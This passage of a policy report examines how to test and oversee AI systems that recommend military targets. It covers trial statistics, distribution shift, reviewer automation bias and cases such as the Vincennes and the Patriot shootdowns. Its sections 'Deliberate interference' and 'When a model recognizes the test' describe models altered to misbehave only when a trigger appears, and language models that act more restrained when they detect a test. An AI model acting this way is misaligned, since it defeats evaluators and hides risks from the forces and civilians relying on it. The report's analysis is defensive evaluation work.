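In the example of the truck at the edge of the village, a program could mistake a hay truck for a rocket carrier. It could also report a position that is 20 minutes old, leave the two people behind the truck out of its harm estimate, or recommend too large a weapon. A single accuracy score combines these errors, although a force might tolerate some far more often than others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models that advise on military decisions, distinguishes legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. The AI Now Institute's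 *Safety and War* argues that developers often use evaluations too narrow to support their claims about safety-critical uses.

The tester also needs a correct answer for every case. That may be easy to get when the task is to identify a type of truck. Deciding whether expected harm would be excessive may require several lawyers working independently, and if they disagree on 8 percent of the cases, the test can't establish an error rate of 1 percent.

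A held-out test uses cases that developers did not use in training. Splitting one collection of images at random isn't enough, because two frames of the same truck, taken a second apart, could end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting by place and date is stricter. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with reuse, since developers who adjust a program after every result gradually fit it to the test.

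For that reason, someone other than the developer should choose and keep the test cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a US request for software that would run the same government-defined tests on any company's model.

A program can score well overall and still misidentify rare civilian objects. Suppose a test of 3,000 ordinary cases includes 30 ambulances. A program that mistook every ambulance for a military vehicle but made no other errors would score 99 percent. Testers should therefore include more ambulances, schools and shelters than a random sample would contain, and report the results for each separately.

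### Counting the trials

Suppose a system breaks a limit in a share p of cases, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 percent, this comes to 0.051 for 58 trials and 0.048 for 59. So a system with a violation rate of 5 percent would complete 59 trials without a violation less than 5 percent of the time, and 59 is the smallest number for which this is true. A system with a higher rate would do so even less often. In this sense, 59 trials without a violation show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most 5 percent. They don't show that the system has a 95 percent chance of having a rate that low, because that chance also depends on how good such systems usually are.

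For low rates, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. To illustrate, the last column below shows each rate applied to 13,000 targets, as if one system had recommended them all. The Pentagon's AI chief counted that many targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still plausible | Violations in 13,000 recommendations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
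| 30 | 9.5% | 1,235 |
| 59 | 5% | 650 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 195 |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

Even if the program got all 30 ambulances right, its error rate could plausibly be 9.5 percent. Similarly, the CONCORD plan that went ahead in 200 tests without a violation could still have a violation rate of 1.5 percent.

Short tests also reject good systems. A system with a true violation rate of 1 percent has a 45 percent chance of at least one violation in 59 trials. Showing a rate of at most 5 percent takes 93 trials if the tester accepts one violation and 124 if the tester accepts two. The tester has to choose how many violations to accept before the trials start. Otherwise, a developer can keep testing until the system passes. A system that breaks a limit 5 percent of the time has about a 39 percent chance of passing the 59-trial test at least once in ten attempts. If the developer repairs a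 fault after a violation, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. Three thousand frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A simulator can easily supply thousands of separate missions, but the violation rate measured in simulation may differ from the rate in real use.

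### Varying the conditions

*Brittle by Design* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) measures how far a policy's performance can fall when conditions change. In its civilian setting, five seaplanes and five small electric aircraft fight a simulated wildfire. Every ten minutes, a reinforcement-learning policy gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting houses or building a line around the fire. The score starts at 1 and falls with burned area, cost, emissions and casualties, and by a further point if the fire escapes the region.

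The researchers trained one policy on fires in Palisades, modeled on the California town that burned in January 2025, another on harder fires in an invented Pyrenees town, and a third on both. Each policy trained on 150,000 fires. The researchers then tested all three on the same 1,000 fires in each place, and also on Salamis, a Greek island that none had seen in training. For comparison, they ran a fixed rule and a program that chose tactics at random.

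| Policy | Average score, Palisades | Average score, Pyrenees | Average score, Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Palisades policy contained 98.1 percent of the fires in Palisades, but random tactics contained 87.9 percent. In the Pyrenees, the same policy contained 6.2 percent, against 5.5 percent for random tactics, and on Salamis its average score was lower than that of random tactics. A tester who had only the Palisades results would have had no warning of these weaker results elsewhere. This is a good reason to include a simple rule and random choices in any test, because if they also score well, the test is too easy to reveal much.

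Even small differences within one place affected performance. A fourth policy, trained on Pyrenees fires that always started at the same point, averaged 0.927 on fires starting there and −0.069 when the starting point varied.

Training on both places gave the best or equal-best results everywhere, including on Salamis. This is encouraging for varied training, but Çetinkaya and colleagues report only one training run for each policy, so luck in training may explain some of the differences. Even with this training, the policy's Palisades score fell from 0.973 to 0.380 when the weather was hotter, drier and windier than in training.

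The policies had perfect information about the fire and a label identifying the scenario, and the aircraft always followed orders. Real forces would have less information, and an enemy, unlike a fire, can study the aircraft and change its behavior to defeat them.

### From the test to the war

If artillery keeps hitting the vehicles that a program detects, surviving crews will change how their vehicles look and move. Test cases therefore become outdated sooner when the system works well. Testers can ask a team to play an enemy who knows the system, but that team may not think of what the real enemy will try.

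Image recognition can perform poorly in a new region even when no enemy interferes with it. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) reports that Maven's image recognition had been trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts tried to use it to monitor refugee movements and found it of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The analysts noticed this problem, but errors would be harder to notice in a program that still found most vehicles but mislabeled local farm equipment.

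Test data also tend to be cleaner than the data used in operations. A tester usually has a current record for every building, while a targeting staff may not, and outdated records reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab. A tester can run the same cases with records that are a month, a year and five years old, then count how often the program still recommends an attack without a warning. Deleting records would similarly test how the program handles missing data.

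A force can reduce these gaps by running the system alongside real operations without showing its recommendations to the people who decide. The data, weather and enemy are then real, and a bad recommendation harms nobody. But staff often can't find out afterwards what a target really was, especially if nobody attacked it, and a few quiet weeks may not include the conditions that matter.

### Testing with users and after updates

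Strikes result from what the program and its users do together. Suppose 10 percent of a program's recommendations are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 percent of these errors in an unhurried trial, 2 percent of all recommendations are errors that get through. If the same reviewers catch only 30 percent at wartime speed, that figure rises to 7 percent, even though the program hasn't changed. The test therefore needs the real screens, the expected workload and the kind of people who will do the job. It also needs enough reviewers, because 3,000 decisions by five people reveal little about how others would perform. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly proposes measures for teams of people and AI, along with tests throughout a model's life.

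Updating or replacing a model can make earlier test results unreliable. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing replacements for Anthropic's models in May 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, expected rivals to release models with similar capabilities every month or two. Staff can rerun thousands of recorded cases on a new model fairly quickly, but trials with reviewers take longer. A sensible rule would require rerunning the recorded cases after every change, and holding new trials with reviewers whenever those results or the reviewers' screen change noticeably.

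*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) described the safety problem early, when developers had begun advertising systems that would both analyze battlefield data and act on it. It calls the wish for better decisions unsurprising, but treats responsible deployment as having its own requirements. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 follow-up from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends sharing performance data with analysts and testers who continue to evaluate the system while it is in use. It also recommends that an officer in each unit document the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents. These records would give testers cases they hadn't thought to include.

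### Deliberate interference

Repeated trials can measure how often errors occur by chance, but an enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Tampering with training data, known as data poisoning, can teach a program a wrong pattern before the force receives it. An enemy can also present deceptive inputs during use, such as false sensor readings. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a third danger, a model altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

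If none of the 3,000 test cases contains the trigger, passing them all is no evidence that the system lacks it. The enemy can also choose when to use the trigger. A force might tolerate one error in 1,000 if the errors are scattered over a year, but not if an enemy can cause them all on the morning of an attack.

Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the trials. They should know where the training data and the model came from, who could have changed them, and whether the version in service is the one the testers examined. A separate team should also try to fool the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models and that hidden behavior can survive such attempts to expose it, but they don't cite a battlefield case. Congress has nonetheless required a security policy for military AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section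 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense act, set a 180-day deadline, which fell in mid-June 2026. According to Legis1, the policy must cover data poisoning.

### When a model recognizes the test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, even if nobody has tampered with it. In Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence about an alignment test cut models' average willingness to start a war by almost two thirds. Testers can leave out such a sentence, but a model might respond to other clues that it is being tested, such as invented place names, unusually tidy briefings or a fixed list of options. Running more trials doesn't help if every trial contains the same clues.

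Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using real requests from staff officers, with the abbreviations, typing errors and missing attachments left in. They can also compare the model's answers in tests with its answers to similar requests in service. If the model urges restraint much more often in the tests, they shouldn't rely on the test results. Matching answers are reassuring only for the kinds of request compared, which may leave out the most dangerous test cases because similar requests may rarely occur in service.

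The problem mainly affects language models. An image classifier has no comparable understanding of what a test is, though it can still depend on a quirk of the test images.

### US requirements and the testing office

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Congress has begun to fill this gap with *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The law required the Pentagon to set up an assessment team by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 1, 2027, to complete a common framework with performance standards, test procedures and documentation rules. The Pentagon must then assess all "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028.

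A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. It must also affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, and support military operations or other work of the department. Maven easily has enough users. A targeting program used by a single cell of 20 people would not qualify on its own, however many targets it nominated. Section 1533 doesn't set a maximum error rate or forbid the use of systems still waiting for assessment.

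Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has moved to shorten the time before use. In its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and lets a board waive requirements that are not in statute. The board cannot waive section 1533, but the framework is not due until 17 months after the strategy. At one new model every two months, a force could adopt eight before then. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing during this period.

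The office that oversees US weapons testing has also shrunk. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts, saying in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The review lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from lawmakers, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), also cites GAO but puts the number before the cuts at 126.

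The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year. Some programs came off the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, not because of staff cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to follow, some outside their expertise, and that the risk of undocumented shortfalls in weapons had grown. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

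GAO's finding of weaker oversight does not show that any weapon is faulty. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the armed services still run their own tests and that former officials said the cuts might not affect safety. But public overseers have less to read, because the office's website no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports by July 31, 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter.

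The House Armed Services Committee has published proposals for the next defense act to set up an AI incident reporting program and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's strategy says the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it gives no estimate of either risk. Still, if a fire-support program would get shells to a surrounded platoon ten minutes sooner, soldiers may die while testers work through 3,000 cases. The current procedure makes mistakes too, and often nobody has measured them.

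Whether testing before use saves lives depends partly on how likely a fault is and how long it would go unnoticed. Suppose a sound system would save two lives a month, a faulty one would lose ten a month, and one month of testing would reliably tell them apart. Testing first means losing the two lives a sound system would have saved that month, while skipping the test means losing ten lives for every month a fault goes unnoticed. If users would notice the fault after two months, testing first saves lives on average when the chance of a fault is above about 9 percent. If they would take a year, that threshold falls to about 1.6 percent. This calculation counts every life equally and assumes a perfect test, so the exact thresholds matter less than the difference between them.

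To support the claim that delaying a new system leads to more deaths, a force could run the old procedure and the new system on the same cases and compare wrong targets, harm to civilians, friendly losses and time. It should also report how much of the time saved changes the outcome. Some of the delay is avoidable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development, and made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's policies. A force can also test a system on live data while the old procedure continues, or use it first for tasks such as resupply.

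Users would notice a fault much sooner in some systems than in others. An artillery observer often sees within minutes that shells have landed in the wrong place. If a program wrongly nominates a civilian as a fighter, the staff may never learn of the mistake, so there is a stronger case for finishing the tests before use.

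## How people review recommendations

When staff are unlikely to discover a wrong nomination after a strike, the review beforehand is the best chance to catch it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because of a flawed presumption about the role people play in using them. Testing that presumption requires examining the conditions reviewers work under and how well they catch errors.

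### What a real check requires

Approval is a check only if the reviewer could find out that a recommendation is wrong and then stop the attack. Suppose a program recommends striking a truck at the edge of a village because it has classified the truck as a rocket carrier. The reviewer needs time to watch the video and a separate source of evidence, since a second screen that repeats the program's classification adds no information. Recent footage from another drone, or a call to the observer who saw the truck arrive, could reveal that a farmer is loading hay.

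A House bill introduced in July 2026 would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help, but a non-AI source isn't always independent. If an AI program got a truck's position from an observer's written report, checking it against the same report wouldn't catch a mistake in the report. Two separate sensors could provide independent evidence even if software processes the data from both.

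The reviewer also has to know what a rocket carrier looks like from above and where the program tends to fail, and needs the authority to reject its recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Otherwise, an organization creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

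Finally, units must not penalize reviewers for rejecting recommendations. A wrong rejection can be easier to notice than a wrong approval. Everyone knows who rejected a launcher that fires the following night, but nobody may ever find out that an approved truck was carrying hay. Judging staff by the number of targets they process makes this imbalance worse. An overseer can ask how many recommendations reviewers rejected last month, how often a superior reversed them, and whether rejections count against anyone being considered for promotion.

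### The time available

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers dividing the targets equally and working those 24 hours without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. Actual review times may have differed, because staff can examine many targets before a war begins. But a force can use the same arithmetic to work out how many reviewers it needs at that pace.

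| Review time per target | Reviewers needed on duty, day and night, for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 3 |
| 14 minutes | 10 |
| 1 hour | 42 |
| 5 hours | 209 |

The 20-second figure comes from the officer's account of Lavender, and the 3-minute and 5-hour figures are the ends of the range the Washington Post reported for Israeli vetting. With eight-hour shifts, the total staff must be three times the number on duty at once, so spending an hour on each target would require about 125 people.

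Careful reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they reject one recommendation in five, they have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which gives ten reviewers 11.5 minutes for each. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 came within four hours, the ten reviewers would have less than five minutes per target, when they would also be under the most stress. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists stress, uncertainty and organizational pressure among the factors that make decisions less reliable when time is short.

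### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's advice too much, leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on the hay truck. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might overlook the two people behind the truck because no yellow box surrounds them.

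Algorithm aversion means wrongly rejecting a machine's advice. It can kill civilians, for instance if a program warns that a building has become a school and an officer ignores the warning out of distrust.

Agreeing with a program isn't a bias in itself. If a program is right 99 percent of the time and the reviewer has no other information, it is reasonable to accept its advice, but the reviewer is then not checking the program's recommendations.

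### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take an online survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

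Participants used the taper of a pictured aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice trials with feedback, they completed ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The first five of these ten were easier than the rest. In each trial, participants gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

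The main results cover the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Share of wrong advice followed, as estimated by regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

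The percentages in the second and third rows appear to be shares of all these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. If 236 cadets each completed five easier trials and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, that would be 519 trials, very close to the 516 in the table. The regression used only the trials in which the advice was wrong, about half of the total, so its percentages are about twice as high. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. The cadets' lower rate is statistically significant in both calculations.

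For someone judging a targeting system, 8.3 percent is the more useful figure, but it leaves out cases where the wrong advice matched a mistake the cadet had already made. Cadets answered 77 percent of the practice trials correctly. If their first answers in the easier trials were equally good, 23 percent of the wrong advice matched such a mistake. Assuming they kept those answers, they gave a wrong final answer about 31 percent of the time when the advice was wrong. The reviewer's own skill therefore matters as much as the ability to resist wrong advice.

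The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because they seem to include people who had no reason to switch. Under the same assumptions, cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials and had already given the correct answer in about 199 of them. Only about 30 of the 229 cases labeled as aversion would then involve a cadet rejecting advice that would have corrected a mistake. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias and that the two groups hardly differed in aversion. Neither conclusion is reliable if most of the cases were people keeping a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that not switching may reflect confidence in the first answer as well as distrust of the AI.

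### How far the result carries over

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. Differences in skill or timing could also explain it. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice trials right, about what they would have scored by guessing, so many of them may have been unable to tell that the advice was wrong. Practice scores had no significant effect in the regression, but five trials are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become common.

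The participants were students who received a small amount of course credit, and their mistakes harmed nobody. An experienced targeting officer may do better, or may be more tired and under more pressure to approve. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

The AI in the survey was wrong about half the time, and no force would knowingly use such an inaccurate program. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely see a program fail have little reason to keep checking it. The cadets' 8.3 percent may therefore be too low for a system that is usually right.

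The 702 civilians came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024. It used representative samples from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and urban samples from China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers more prone to automation bias, but the study didn't test that, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone.

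Paul Lushenko's 2025 conjoint experiment measured US military members' attitudes toward AI. Participants in a conjoint experiment judge invented descriptions whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, Lushenko's research found that military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its use and oversight. Lushenko told Small Wars Journal (2026) that soldiers and the public both believe people should oversee these tools. This is useful evidence about attitudes, but it doesn't show whether officers who believe in oversight would notice a wrong target.

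### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output.

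The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The data recorded by Aegis showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew didn't overrule a clear message that this was an airliner. One operator reported a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft, and others then reported a descent that the data did not show. The ship's large screens didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work that out from changing numbers on a smaller display.

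The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The case is therefore stronger evidence that people can misread correct data than it is that they distrust machines.

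The opposite failure happened in March 2003, early in the Iraq war, when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too generic and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and could not easily check with anyone else because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

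The board of inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but the training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days after the loss of the Tornado, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended giving operators more control over the system. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 US and allied Patriot units. This created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to result in a death.

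### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who record their own judgment first have something to compare with the program's. Every participant in the West Point experiment did this, so the experiment can't show whether the practice helped. Better evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than only explaining the advice did, but participants liked these designs less.

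Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In a 2022 study, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who gave a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

In targeting, hiding the program's label doesn't fully hide its judgment, because reviewers usually receive an image only after the program has flagged it. A unit could mix in some unflagged images so that receiving an image is no longer a hint. It should also send disagreements to a third person instead of letting the first reviewer decide whether to ask for help.

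### Showing uncertainty and sources

A display can show a program's confidence and the sources of its information. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested showing confidence with 30 pilots, who used an aid for handling wing icing in a flight simulator. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working.

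In the West Point experiment, the survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets switched answers after 8.5 percent of the advice from the first group and 4.6 percent from the second, while for civilians the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust was well calibrated. Responding to the description was sensible, but in this experiment both groups of advisers were right equally often. A misleading confidence score could therefore influence trained people more than untrained ones. Before a unit displays such scores, a tester should check their accuracy on recent cases from the place where the unit will operate.

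Written explanations are less promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti that found the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A link to the original image, with its date, gives the reviewer something to check, while a paragraph justifying the program's conclusion may only make it more persuasive.

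### Planted errors

A force can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The software must remove each planted recommendation after the reviewer decides on it, so that it can never reach a unit that might act on it by firing.

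Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of simulated luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. Reviewers may similarly miss wrong targets when a program is usually right. However, the participants were not professionals, and looking for an object differs from judging how somebody is using a truck.

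Measuring performance precisely requires many planted errors. If a staff catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to 90 percent. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If most of the planted targets are obviously tractors, a high score is weak evidence of how reviewers would handle a rocket carrier that changed hands last week. Reviewers may reject far too much if commanders punish individuals for missing planted errors, so a unit should also insert some recommendations known to be correct.

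### A second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70 percent of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9 percent get past both. If they look at the same misleading image and make the same mistakes, 30 percent get past both, and the second reviewer adds delay without catching any more errors.

In a 2000 flight simulator experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events that the automation failed to report. The participants were students, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a second reviewer doubles the protection.

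A second reviewer is more likely to help if they use different evidence and don't know what the first reviewer decided. But if two people had to review every target separately, the ten reviewers in the earlier calculation would have about seven minutes for each review instead of 14. A force could reserve the second review for cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as targets near homes.

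Gaube and colleagues describe another way to divide the work. Some people check individual recommendations as they arrive, while others watch the system over weeks and can have it redesigned or retrained. Only the second group is likely to notice that one drone feed produces most of the false alarms, or that approvals rise sharply toward the end of each night shift.

### Slowing down

The Patriot inquiry describes a case in which waiting would probably have prevented the deaths. It is less clear how much waiting would have helped aboard the Vincennes. With more time, somebody might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew already expected an attack and could also have made more mistaken reports.

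Waiting can be dangerous too, since a real anti-radiation missile might have killed the Patriot crew. But many targets, such as a bridge or an empty command post, will usually still be there tomorrow. A force can set a minimum review time for targets that aren't urgent and require someone to give a reason for treating a target as urgent.

The review process needs a rule for when reviewers fall behind. Making unreviewed targets wait reduces the number of strikes, while shortening reviews to keep up reduces the protection for civilians, and reports that count only approvals won't show that loss. The log should therefore record how long each reviewer had the evidence open, although a long time doesn't prove that the reviewer was thinking about the target.

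### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also become less able to check a program the longer they rely on it. An analyst who hasn't searched raw video for two years may no longer notice what the program leaves out. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) introduces an August essay by Emelia Probasco, who led the study of the 18th Airborne Corps, on how growing use of AI could affect human judgment in the armed forces.

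The best-known measurement of how using AI affects people's work without it comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the months before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4 percent afterward. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the decline. The open literature has no comparable figures for targeting staff.

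A force could track how well its analysts work without the program by having them regularly work through recorded cases unaided and comparing their scores over time. These sessions would also help analysts keep some of their skill. They matter most for new analysts, who may never have done the job by hand. When 20 people replace a cell of 2,000, most of the jobs where analysts used to learn the work are gone.

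### The September 2026 hearing and the case for training

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI on September 16, 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's news report, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The report concludes that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a real choice, according to a Russian summary of it, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026).

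Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments adopt rules and guarantees. A coalition letter to Congress, published by ARI, instead proposes allowing these systems if a person approves each target with enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment."

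People who favor wider use reply that a human already makes the decision, with help from the software. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, expressed confidence that a human is in the loop during strikes. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, told a conference that AI was there to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it. In testimony to the committee that month, Stanley (2026) credited Maven's success to engineers who worked alongside its users and built tools around the way people make decisions. Designing software around its users may well improve their reviews, but none of these statements establishes how many wrong targets they catch.

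Kahn and colleagues offer the strongest evidence for training. They conclude that people can use military AI safely and effectively with training and practice, but they call this evidence initial. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Skitka and colleagues also found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, but it did not reduce errors of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't measure.

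The content of the training also matters, since the Patriot crew had learned to trust the system. Even excellent training can't give a reviewer independent footage of the truck, or more than 14 minutes per target when ten reviewers have 1,000 targets a day. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that procedures instructing soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual is biased.

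A force that says its training is sufficient could support the claim by planting errors during an exercise at wartime pace and reporting how many its reviewers caught. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions that lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could ask for that catch rate, how many minutes each reviewer had, and what share of the errors were things the program had failed to flag.

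## What is known from strikes in which AI was used

A force can plant wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch. After a real strike on the wrong place, investigators have to start from the damage and work back to the check that should have prevented it.

Suppose an AI program labeled a truck a rocket carrier, but the truck was carrying hay. If the program had clear, current video, the fault lies in the model. If it relied on an outdated report, the fault lies in the data. If an observer had seen the hay but couldn't tell the people deciding, or if nobody had the job of checking, the fault lies in the organization. To distinguish a model fault from a data fault, investigators can rerun the same version of the software with corrected data and see whether the recommendation disappears. They can do this only if the force kept the software version, its inputs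 and outputs, and a log of what each person opened and approved.

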